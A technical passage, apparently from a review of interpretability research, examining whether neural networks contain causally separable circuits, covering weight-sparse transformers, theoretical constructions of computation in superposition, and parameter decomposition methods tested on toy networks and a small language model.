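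Small circuits are not clusters, because most of their components' connections lead elsewhere in the network. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it was, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. But these components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit for counting nested brackets is even less isolated. Its simplified form has four connections, while its six components have 283. Both circuits are short paths through shared wiring, so a search for clusters could easily miss them.

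The neuron that registers the kind of quotation mark is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The toy networks stored anticorrelated features the same way, as opposite directions on one line. This is harmless here because a string opens with only one kind of mark, and the pair could also be called a single feature with two values. Limiting connections doesn't prevent such sharing, since two features on one neuron need just one incoming connection each. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts still spread over several components that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of components may be advantageous.

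Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the model's real computation. Pruning carries this risk because a search for the smallest set of parts that can do a task may find one that the full network doesn't rely on in the same way. Gao and colleagues themselves say that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

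Another way to judge these models avoids choosing tasks and circuits at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single nonzero weights from MLP layers and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short descriptions of those places as computer code, for instance "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied and measured what share of the damage this repaired, which they call recovery. They also restored it only where the description did not apply, which gives the inverse. The score is

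score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

and a weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of sampled weights that passed on text the describing model had not seen. The stricter test used ten further samples of text and required a reliably high average.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
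| Weight-sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, mixed text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches neither column. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they share a design and training text. Their figures on the stricter test are 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. The code model's figure may be higher partly because code is probably easier to describe from neighbouring words.

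Such a description states when a weight matters but not what it does. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine incoming weights, and the method gave them separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These descriptions help predict where the effects of removing a single connection will appear, but they aren't evidence of a larger part with its own function. The rates also changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although sparse models always had higher rates. The descriptions could cover only nearby words, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound. Even so, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the stricter test.

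Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they doubt that sparse networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. Extra connections burden an organism, but on present hardware, a developer who wants the most capable model for a given budget has a strong reason to keep them.

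## Can circuits share neurons and still be causally separate?

A circuit that shares neurons with other circuits is hard to find as a cluster, but it may still be possible to change it without damaging the others. Keeping circuits separate in this way is harder than storing features in overlapping directions, because a circuit's weights stay in the network even on inputs where the circuit isn't needed. If thousands of circuits use the same neurons, every input passes through all of their weights, and the errors in one layer feed into the next. Researchers have worked out theoretically when such circuits can still run almost independently.

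### From storing features to computing with them

In earlier mathematical work on simple logic, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that takes a list of features, each present or absent, and computes whether both features in each pair are present. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for a thousand features. In the paper's design, each neuron instead receives a random selection of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are present. To check whether fur and wheels are both present, for example, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

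Suppose ten neurons are connected to both fur and wheels, and one of the ten is also connected to snow. A photograph with fur and wheels activates all ten, so their average activation is 1. A photograph with fur and snow activates only one, so the average is 0.1. This error stays small as long as few features are present at once.

For a fixed number of present features, the width this design needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of the total number of features. But it saves neurons only at enormous sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons before constant factors, compared with half a trillion for one neuron per pair of features.

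Over several layers, small errors can grow until they drown out the signal. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that only remove errors. This is possible because their features are always 0 or 1, so a value of 0.1 can be pushed back towards 0. They list both this restriction and the assumption that features are sparse as limitations.

A network can also store far more features than it can compute. Storage capacity can grow exponentially with width, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for certain families of tasks, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. The argument is easiest to follow for a network whose weights can be set to put *m* features in any order. There are *m*! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(*m*!) bits, which is roughly *m* log *m*. A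 layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *m* log *m* can't be much larger than *n*².

Shi and colleagues point out that this limit applies to an architecture that can carry out every task in the family. A network built for one particular task may need less. Still, the result suggests that the number of weights, more than the number of neurons, determines how many separate computations a network can perform.

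### Many small networks inside a large one

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers extended this approach from logic gates to arbitrary small networks, and sketched a way to compress many of these networks into one larger one. Two of the researchers published a corrected construction in 2025.

The construction starts with *T* small circuits, each an ordinary network with several layers of *d* neurons. The large network has the same number of layers and *D* neurons in each, where *D* is less than *Td*, so the circuits cannot all have neurons of their own. At most *z* circuits are active on any input, and the others receive only zeros. In layer *l*, circuit *t* computes

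*a_t*(*l*) = ReLU(*w_t*(*l*) *a_t*(*l* − 1))

where *a_t* is its list of *d* activations and *w_t* is its own small weight matrix.

The designers divide each layer of the large network into *d* blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on. Within its block, each circuit neuron has *S* copies, a number they call the redundancy. The embedding matrix *E_t* makes the copies. It has one column for each of the circuit's neurons, with a one for every copy and zeros elsewhere. The unembedding matrix *U_t* averages the copies to recover the original activation:

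*U_t* = *E_t*ᵀ / *S*

The weights of the large network, from the second layer on, are then a sum over all the circuits:

*W*(*l*) = Σ_t *E_t*(*l*) *w_t*(*l*) *U_t*(*l* − 1)

Each term reads from right to left. *U_t* recovers the circuit's activations from the previous layer, *w_t* does the circuit's own computation, and *E_t* copies the result to the circuit's neurons in the next layer.

Any two circuits may share at most one position in each block, so a neuron in one circuit shares at most one of its copies with any neuron in the other. The designers also reassign the positions in every layer. In their first implementation, which did not do this, the same circuits kept interfering with each other and the errors became much larger.

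For example, take a network with *D* = 4,000 and circuits with *d* = 4, so that each block has 1,000 neurons. With 4,000 circuits and *S* = 5, each block holds 20,000 copies, and each neuron serves about 20 circuits. A circuit has 16 weights per layer, and each of them connects five copies to five copies, so the circuit uses 400 of the large network's weights in each layer. Together the circuits use 1.6 million weights per layer, counting repeats, out of 16 million, which averages 0.1 circuits per weight, compared with 20 per neuron. If the positions are close to random, about nine in ten weights serve no circuit, and nearly all the rest serve exactly one.

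This network would fail the other tests of modularity. A search for clusters should find little, because the 20 circuits that use a neuron connect it to different neurons in the next layer. The circuits also can't each have their own directions, because together they have 16,000 activations per layer and the layer has only 4,000 dimensions.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a neuron in one circuit has an activation of 0.6, which all five of its copies should hold. If another active circuit adds 1 to one of those copies, the average becomes 0.8. The designers call this error of 0.2 embedding overlap, because an active circuit's signal spills into circuits that share its neurons. Most pairs of circuits share no neurons, so the typical error is much smaller. Its root-mean-square size in an inactive circuit is about √(*zd*/*D*), or 0.045 of the signal in the example with two active circuits.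 In an active circuit, only the other *z* − 1 active circuits contribute, which gives 0.032.

The largest error comes from propagation, which begins in the second layer. A small spill into an inactive circuit passes through that circuit's weights and can then re-enter an active circuit. Because every circuit's weights are always present, this error depends on the total number of circuits, not just the number of active ones. Unless suppressed, it would grow by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*) per layer, which is 2 in the example.

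The ReLUs prevent this as long as inactive circuits tolerate some noise. An inactive circuit must still output zero when its inputs are slightly above or below zero. Neurons that serve only inactive circuits then stay silent and pass nothing on. With two active circuits in the example, at most 40 of the 4,000 neurons in a layer are on, and errors can travel only through those. The remaining propagation error in an active circuit at layer *l* is about

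√((*l* − 1) *z* *T* *d*² / *D*²)

For the example, this comes to 0.09 of the signal in the second layer and 0.2 in the sixth, before constant factors.

The third error arises when interference changes whether a ReLU is on or off. It adds nothing further, because the estimates for the other two errors already cover the worst case for which neurons are on.

These are average errors. For every circuit to work on every input, the designers estimate that √(*z*² log(*T*) *T* *d*² / *D*²) must be small, which limits the number of circuits to the order of

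*D*² / (*z*² *d*²)

up to logarithmic factors.

The 2024 version got the propagation of errors wrong. It placed each circuit along random directions, so every circuit overlapped slightly with every other. Its noise estimate was right for a single layer, but over several layers the errors would have grown too large. The main conclusion still holds after the correction: the number of circuits scales with the number of weights in the network. The mistake also shows that experiments on networks with only one computing layer can mislead, because the most serious error never appears in them.

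### A test with hand-set weights

The researchers then tested the construction by setting the weights of a network by hand. Each small circuit had four neurons and rotated a point in the plane by its own fixed angle, once per layer. Plain rotation doesn't tolerate noise, because it turns a small input into an equally small output instead of zero. The researchers therefore gave each circuit an indicator *α*, which was 1 if the circuit was active and 0 if it was not, and allowed the rotation only when *α* was 1. In every layer, two neurons cleaned up the indicator by calculating

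ReLU(2*α* − 0.5) − ReLU(2*α* − 1.5)

This gives exactly 0 for any *α* up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for any *α* from 0.75 up, so small errors disappear.

The construction also assumes that the weights of different circuits are unrelated. The rotation circuits violated this assumption because they all contained the same kind of indicator. The researchers had to separate the circuits' average weights from the differences between circuits and embed the two in different ways. Circuits in a trained network may well resemble one another too, in which case their errors can add up systematically instead of partly cancelling.

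The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits, a little more than twice as many as would fit without sharing. Each circuit neuron had six copies. A circuit counted as failing once its error was as large as the signal, since it then did no better than guessing the average answer.

| Active circuits | Rotations the average circuit completed, out of five | Rotations every circuit completed |
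|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 1 |
| Three | 3 | 0 |

The errors mostly matched the predictions while they were small. Once they grew large enough to turn on neurons that should have been silent, those neurons let through more errors, which turned on more neurons. The researchers call this a seizure, and it starts in the indicators of inactive circuits.

The redundancy helps explain why a second active circuit did so much harm. With six copies, sharing a neuron with one active circuit raises an inactive circuit's indicator to about 0.17, which the clean-up removes. Sharing with two raises it to 0.33, above the threshold of 0.25. In a network of this size, about ten of the 557 circuits would exceed the threshold this way on a typical input with two active circuits.

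The researchers think they could keep the computation stable for many more layers by adding error correction, but that fitting in many more circuits would be very difficult. Others have looked for better designs, and *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that Gibson found a hand-designed network with no error for the special case in which exactly one circuit is active at a time.

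### How many circuits fit

For the network with *D* = 4,000, *d* = 4 and *z* = 2, the possible answers differ by a factor of 250:

| Basis for the estimate | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| Each circuit has its own neurons | 1,000 |
| Scaling term *D*²/(*z*²*d*²), before constants and logarithms | 250,000 |
| No two circuits share two positions in a block, with *S* = 5 | at most 49,950 |
| Working range from the hand-coded test | about 4,000 |

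The scaling term shows how capacity grows with width, but it greatly overstates how many circuits this network could hold. With 250,000 circuits, the average error in the second layer would be about 0.7 of the signal. The rule on shared positions also allows at most 49,950 circuits, because no two circuits may use the same ordered pair of neurons. A block has 1,000 × 999 such pairs, and each circuit uses 5 × 4 of them.

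The last row comes from a discussion of the rotation test, in which one of the researchers said that the framework works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below about 0.004. This quantity is the number of weights in the circuits divided by the number in the large network, so the circuits' weights can total at most about 0.4 per cent of the network's. For the test network, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. Sharing allows more circuits only in wider networks. At 4,000 neurons, the limit is 4,000 circuits, four times as many as would fit without sharing, if the 0.004 threshold still holds at that width.

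The researcher did not say how many active circuits this range assumes. The test's predictions fitted best when one circuit was active. If the range applies only to that case, it probably shrinks when two are active. The average error depends on *zT*, which would reduce 4,000 circuits to 2,000. The worst-case error depends on *z*²*T*, which would reduce them to 1,000, leaving no benefit from sharing neurons.

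Five copies per neuron may also be too few. On a typical input, about two of the 4,000 circuits would be inactive but share neurons with both active circuits, and each would receive 0.4 of a full signal. Circuits with the same tolerance as the rotation circuits would need nine copies to keep that signal below 0.25. The counting rule would still allow up to 13,875 circuits, but each neuron would then serve about 36 of them. So 4,000 is a plausible size for the example, but it is not a demonstrated capacity.

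### Changing one circuit

The work on this construction focuses on how many circuits a network can run and does not include a calculation of how changing one circuit affects another. The estimate below uses the construction's formulas and is not a published result.

Suppose an experimenter replaces the weights *w_u* of circuit *u* in one layer with *w_u* + *Δ*. The weights of the large network then change by *E_u Δ U_u*. Now take an input on which circuit *t* is active and *u* is not. If the neurons involved stay on, the activations of *t* change by

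*U_t*(*l*) *E_u*(*l*) *Δ* *U_u*(*l* − 1) *E_t*(*l* − 1) *a_t*(*l* − 1)

Again reading from the right, *U_u E_t* gives the part of *t*'s activity that leaks into *u*. The change *Δ* acts on this leak, and *U_t E_u* gives the part of the result that leaks back into *t*. Each of these two cross-projections reduces the effect to about √(*d*/*D*) of its previous size, in root mean square over pairs of circuits. Together they reduce it to about *d*/*D*, which in the example is 1/1,000 of the effect that the same change would have on *t* if made in *t*'s own weights.

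The average effect comes from a very small fraction of circuit pairs. Two circuits have about a 1 in 40 chance of sharing neurons in any one layer. A direct effect requires them to share neurons in two successive layers, which happens for about one pair in 1,600. The relative effect is 1/*S*², or 4 per cent, for those pairs and zero for all others.

If *u* is also active, the change acts on *u*'s full signal and leaks only once, so the typical effect rises to √(*d*/*D*), about 3 per cent. It reaches 20 per cent if the two circuits share neurons in that layer. But if only two of the 4,000 circuits are active at a time, a given pair will rarely be active together.

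The effects of changing many circuits add up slowly because they are mostly unrelated. If the experimenter replaced all the other circuits at once, the effect on *t* would be about √4,000 times 1/1,000, or 6 per cent. This matches the construction's formula for propagation error in the second layer with one active circuit, because propagation error is the combined effect of all the other circuits' weights.

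Whether a circuit can be removed without disturbing others depends on how the experimenter intervenes. Subtracting *E_u w_u U_u* from a layer's weights deletes circuit *u* from that layer, changing 400 of 16 million weights and leaving the other circuits almost undisturbed. Silencing the 20 neurons that *u* uses would also disable *u*, but about 95 other circuits would lose one copy in five and a fifth of their signal. A researcher who tested this network only by silencing neurons would find that every neuron matters to many tasks and could wrongly conclude that no circuit can be removed separately.

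The precise intervention requires knowing *E_u* and *U_u*, which the designers chose. In a trained network, someone would first have to find the equivalent matrices, though the circuits can be causally separable even if no one has found them.

### When separability fails

The calculation holds only under the construction's conditions. If too many circuits are active, their spills add up and inactive circuits begin to fire. Small interventions may then have large effects, because a little extra noise can turn on a neuron and start a seizure. Circuits can therefore be highly separable on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones that activate many circuits together.

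An average error can also hide such failures. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that a layer's expected share of wrong answers can be below 10⁻²¹ while the layer still gets at least one answer wrong on most inputs, if it has enough outputs. Anyone who claims that circuits are separable should specify whether the other circuits must work on average or all at once.

Inactive circuits must also tolerate noise, and so must any replacement the experimenter puts in. If the replacement for *u* has a bias that makes it fire without input, it will be active on every input, take up one of the *z* places, and constantly interfere with its neighbours. Some evidence suggests that real networks suppress noise. Hänni and colleagues cite a study of the language model GPT-2 Small in which slightly altering the activations barely changed the output, which they call weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor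 Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions later evidence of the same kind from large language models.

The circuits must also do unrelated work. The researchers who ran the rotation test suspect that much of what language models memorise doesn't meet this condition. A model that stores both that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris could use one set of neurons for everything that leads to "Paris". Changing those neurons would alter both facts, with or without superposition. In preliminary work on GPT-2 Small, one of the researchers rarely found simple circuit pieces outnumbering the neurons in a layer. If that holds up, real models may fit far fewer circuits into their neurons than this construction allows, and dependence between circuits may matter more than interference.

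A hand-built network also doesn't show what training finds. Small experiments have had mixed results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. When they penalised the square of the error, as is usual, the network learned half the functions perfectly and did not learn the rest. When they penalised the fourth power, which punishes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions, much like the shared codes that Hänni and colleagues had designed. The output was systematically too small, which limited how much each function leaked into the others.

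This result replaced an earlier claim that a similar network computed in superposition under the ordinary squared error. Shi and colleagues describe how Bhagat and others traced that network's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Developers don't train language models on a fourth-power error, so the newer experiment doesn't show that language models share neurons this way.

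It is also limited evidence about separability. Setting one input's weights to zero would delete its function and leave the others intact, but only because every input enters the network through its own connections. The network has one computing layer, so propagation errors never arise. In the 2025 construction, the designers expect these errors to force each circuit onto a small share of the neurons, since any neuron that lets signal through also lets noise through. One of them trained single-layer toy networks and found that the circuits connected sparsely to neurons only after she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network. She describes this work as unfinished and thinks the squared-error loss she used is probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

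## Do trained networks contain causally separable mechanisms?

To test separability in a trained network, researchers first have to find its circuits, and a poor search can lead them to overestimate or underestimate how separable the network is.

One way to search for separable mechanisms is to keep the trained weights fixed and learn a mask, which marks each weight as kept or deleted, to find a small set of weights that can still do one subtask. In 2021, Csordás and colleagues used weight masks to test whether networks use separate weights for different subtasks and reuse the same weights when a subtask recurs. For example, a network that computes (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) could use one set of weights for both sums and another for the product, or it could learn addition separately for each sum. Someone could safely correct the network's addition only if the weights for the sums were separate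 from those for the product, and they would have to make the correction twice if the network had learned addition twice.

Masks work less well when circuits share weights, because a mask can't divide a weight between circuits. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) says that masks on individual weights can preserve a network's behaviour but typically leave tangled connections rather than clearly separated components, so its method masks whole neurons or channels. This would not help with the hand-built network of the previous section, where each neuron served about 20 circuits.

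### Weights as a sum of components

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list, *θ*, and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length:

*θ* = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ + … + *θ_C*

Each *θ_c* is a component, and ideally each component is one mechanism. A weight of 0.5 can be the sum of 0.3 from one component and 0.2 from another, so mechanisms can share weights as well as neurons. The hand-built network had this form, since each layer's matrix was a sum with one term per circuit.

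There are endless ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, so the components have to meet further requirements. Largely the same group of researchers has developed three versions of the method. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) presented the latest online in May, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A paper version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) has the same title and is dated April. The latest method has four requirements:

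- The components sum to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.
- Any subset of components that includes the needed ones reproduces the network's output.

The pentagon network, which stores five features in two neurons, can meet all four on photographs that contain only one feature. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and each component is the matrix with every column but one set to zero. On a photograph of fur, only the fur component is necessary. Keeping the wheel component as well adds a reading of at most 0.447 to the wheel output, which the bias of −0.447 cancels. Keeping the snow component adds a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output is therefore the same whichever of the other four components are kept.

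Deleting the fur component also has no effect on a photograph of snow, whereas deleting the fur direction from the activations nearly erased the snow output. The features' weights are therefore separable even though the features overlap in activation space. When a photograph contains both fur and snow, the network wrongly outputs wheels, and reproducing this error requires the wheel component as well as the fur and snow components.

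### Why any subset has to work

Let *S*(*x*) be the set of components needed on input *x*. The last requirement is that, for every set *T* that contains *S*(*x*),

*f*(*x*; Σ_{c in T} *θ_c*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *θ*)

where *f* is the network's output. An easier test would remove all the unneeded components at once and check only that one result. But suppose that on some input, component A raises an output by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the easier test would count both as unneeded, even though removing either one alone changes the output by 5.

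Someone could also cheat on the easier test by inventing, for each training input, a component that gives the right output by itself, and marking it as needed on that input only. Braun and colleagues point out that this is a lookup table, which anyone could write without examining the network's internals. It fails the stricter test because leaving in the components made for other inputs would disrupt the output.

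The stricter requirement tests causal separability because, if it holds, an experimenter can delete a component and affect only the inputs that need it. It also lets researchers combine explanations. If one input needs components 1 and 2 and another needs 2 and 3, keeping all three must work for both.

However, the test doesn't check whether mechanisms that work on the same input can be separated. In the switch network, deleting block A stops block B from working. When the switch is on, both blocks are needed, so the test doesn't require removing either one. A network could therefore pass even if some of its mechanisms depended entirely on others.

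### Toy networks with known mechanisms

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then keeps the *k* components with the largest contributions and trains them to reproduce the output together. Other terms in the loss keep the components simple and make them sum to the original weights. Training did not yet include the any-subset requirement.

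The researchers tested it on toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied, including the pentagon. A standard factorisation of the pentagon's matrix finds at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows. The new method found all five columns. Their directions were almost exactly right, but their lengths were about a tenth too short. The method was brittle in this case and worked only after a special adjustment to how it estimated contributions.

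The second version, from June 2025, replaced these estimates with deliberate damage. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form

*u_c* *v_c*ᵀ

Such a subcomponent projects a layer's input onto *v_c* and adds a proportional amount of *u_c* to the layer's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent computations on features in superposition.

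Each subcomponent has a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 on each input, which a small auxiliary network learns to predict. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If *g* is 0, its strength can be anything from nothing to full. The output must stay the same despite this, while a penalty pushes every *g* towards zero. Training in this way samples from the any-subset requirement, with partial removals included.

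On the toy networks, the components came closer to the true columns:

| Toy network | Method | Match in direction (1 is perfect) | Length relative to the true column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 neurons | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 neurons | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 neurons | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 neurons | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

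Both teams also decomposed a network that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Attribution-based decomposition found a component for each input. To test these components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The error rose only slightly if the component for the active input was kept, but rose a lot if it was removed. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, so removing them sometimes raised the error unexpectedly.

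This network is weaker evidence than the pentagon, because its true mechanisms are uncertain. Bhagat and others later traced its apparent advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs, and Shi and colleagues note that its full mechanism was left unresolved. The two methods also gave different results for its output weights. The attribution-based version split them into about 100 components, one per input. The stochastic version produced 50 subcomponents that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single mechanism that serves every input. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known which result to expect, and they attribute the earlier split into 100 components to a badly chosen *k*.

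### A small language model

The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a search for the removals that change the output most. During training, it chooses some of the values of *r* this way, within the limits that each *g* allows. It also penalises subcomponents that are needed often, which discourages it from merging mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large, varied collection of text. They left out the weights that convert between tokens (words or pieces of words) and activations, leaving about 28 million parameters in 24 matrices. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available. On average, the model needed 205 of the subcomponents used, or 2.1 per cent, for each token.

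These 24 matrices could have a combined rank of up to 18,432, which is more than the 10,000 subcomponents, though some individual matrices may have more subcomponents than their rank. The decomposition therefore doesn't suggest that this model has far more mechanisms than its dimensions can keep separate.

The next table shows how well the model predicted new text when only some of the subcomponents were kept. The last column converts each loss into training progress. A value of 12 per cent means that the reduced model did about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training.

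| What stays in | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Under random removals, the probability of the correct next token typically fell by about 12 per cent. The loss looks much worse when measured as equivalent training because progress late in training is slow. For comparison, the researchers cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions that reduced GPT-4 to the equivalent of 10 per cent of its training, although it replaced the activations of only one layer. The model also did better with random amounts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents than with none of them. Many of them must therefore contribute a little, and which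 ones count as unneeded depends partly on how much error one accepts.

Adversarial removals did far more damage. The adversarial search adjusts the strengths of the unneeded subcomponents step by step, and more steps make the attack stronger. The researchers measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original predictions |
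|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means roughly that the probability of a token the original model would have chosen typically falls by a factor of 2.3. At 3.84, the factor is about 46. After 160 steps, almost nothing of the original predictions remains. The wrong combination of subcomponents that the method marks as unneeded can therefore destroy the output.

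### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

The size of the mechanisms researchers find depends heavily on how strict their test is. Braun and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind a model's prediction of "her", with probability 0.586, after "The princess lost". They found a set of six when the kept subcomponents only had to work by themselves, but the set grew to 150 when it also had to withstand adversarial removals.

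| Probability of "her" | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All others removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Others removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others removed adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Together, the six give a simple explanation of the prediction. Some carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and others respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. They also work for "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the parts of the network that would predict something else, so the prediction depends on many parts that this explanation omits. Even the larger set doesn't fully pass, since its probability drops below the original under attack.

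The researchers suspect that the same problem affects most earlier work on finding subnetworks, including with learned masks. Their comparison supports this, at least for methods that test only whether the chosen subnetwork is sufficient. A high score can even be a warning sign, because the six subcomponents predicted "her" more confidently than the full model did.

The same experiment offers some evidence about reuse, the other question Csordás and colleagues asked. For "The prince lost", the strict search found 160 subcomponents that help predict "his". Of the 150 found for the princess sentence, 95 were also among these 160, at the same positions in the sentence. The shared subcomponents include those that respond to "lost", but not those that carry the information that the subject is female. So the model seems to use many of the same subcomponents for both pronouns and to add separate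 ones for gender.

Another example comes closer to testing removal. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting two subcomponents lowered this to 0.046, and much of the probability moved to other closing symbols, such as ")". The model could no longer choose the right kind of bracket but could still predict a closing symbol. However, this is only a single dissociation on one prompt.

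### Editing one subcomponent

Braun and colleagues also changed a mechanism instead of removing it. They chose a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that strongly promoted the letter "o". The model then tended to turn every emoticon into a surprised face. A simple rule about colons would also have affected ordinary ones.

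They measured the manual edit's side effects on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on ordinary text, and compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. The LoRA training rewarded the same change and penalised side effects. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but larger ones on ordinary text. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both measures.

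The edit is evidence that the subcomponent has a fairly specific function. But LoRA made the same change with fewer side effects and without identifying any mechanism, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited part is a natural unit. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons. They think better editing techniques could close the gap with LoRA, and that their approach could be useful where labelled examples are scarce.

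### How much robustness is enough

The adversarial results are the most serious problem for the claim of causal separability. Shi and colleagues conclude that the language model's decomposition only partly satisfies the any-subset requirement.

Braun and colleagues agree that their decomposition is less robust than they would like, and expect a better adversarial search during training to help. But they argue that complete robustness isn't the right goal, because even unused mechanisms leak small amounts of noise into one another, and an adversary can select the ones whose noise adds up in the same direction. This could happen even in the hand-built network, whose circuits are separate by design. The test is also stricter than removing whole mechanisms, because it may remove one subcomponent of a mechanism and keep another.

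This defence is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what a decomposition must do to meet the requirement. The researchers suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals that people would realistically make. By that standard, the results of the random removals are fairly encouraging for someone who wants to disable a few parts on ordinary text, but less so for someone who plans to remove many carefully chosen parts or needs a guarantee for every input.

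### From subcomponents to mechanisms

Each of the language model's 10,000 subcomponents lies in a single matrix, but a mechanism may need several directions and layers, so the subcomponents can't be counted as 10,000 separate mechanisms. In the 2025 toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues could group the subcomponents by hand because they knew or could easily see which belonged together. They left a general procedure for grouping them to later work.

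The 2026 method groups subcomponents that tend to be needed at the same time, aiming for the shortest overall description. One resulting group responds to opening angle brackets and has subcomponents in two layers. But the researchers did not carefully tune the setting that controls group size. The method also groups only subcomponents needed at the same position in a text. A mechanism that copies information from an earlier word may use some subcomponents at that word and others at the later one, and the method would miss the connection.

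They reply that single subcomponents were usually interpretable, so they rarely needed to group them. Interpreting single subcomponents is enough to describe what parts of the network respond to, but replacing a whole mechanism requires knowing everything that belongs to it. The emoticon edit, for example, changed only one of at least six subcomponents that respond to emoticons.

The method also makes it harder to treat standard parts of a language model, such as attention heads, as mechanisms. Most of the subcomponents that determine what attention heads attend to have weight in every head of their layer. Braun and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that heads share computation, but their case studies also suggest it. If heads do share computation, removing one would damage several mechanisms without fully removing any of them.

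### Found or imposed

A method that rewards sparse parts may produce them whether or not the network has any. The researchers assume, but do not claim to have tested, that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would not be modular and could not be decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that readers would first have to accept "philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist in non-toy networks".

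Shi and colleagues mainly reply that the requirements make it hard for the method to invent components. The components have to add up to the actual weights, and extra ones can't go unnoticed, because the output must be preserved even when they are left in. The best evidence for this comes from repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents. They report that the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, counting only those active at least once in a million tokens. With transcoders, which approximate a layer using a dictionary of simpler functions, the number in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

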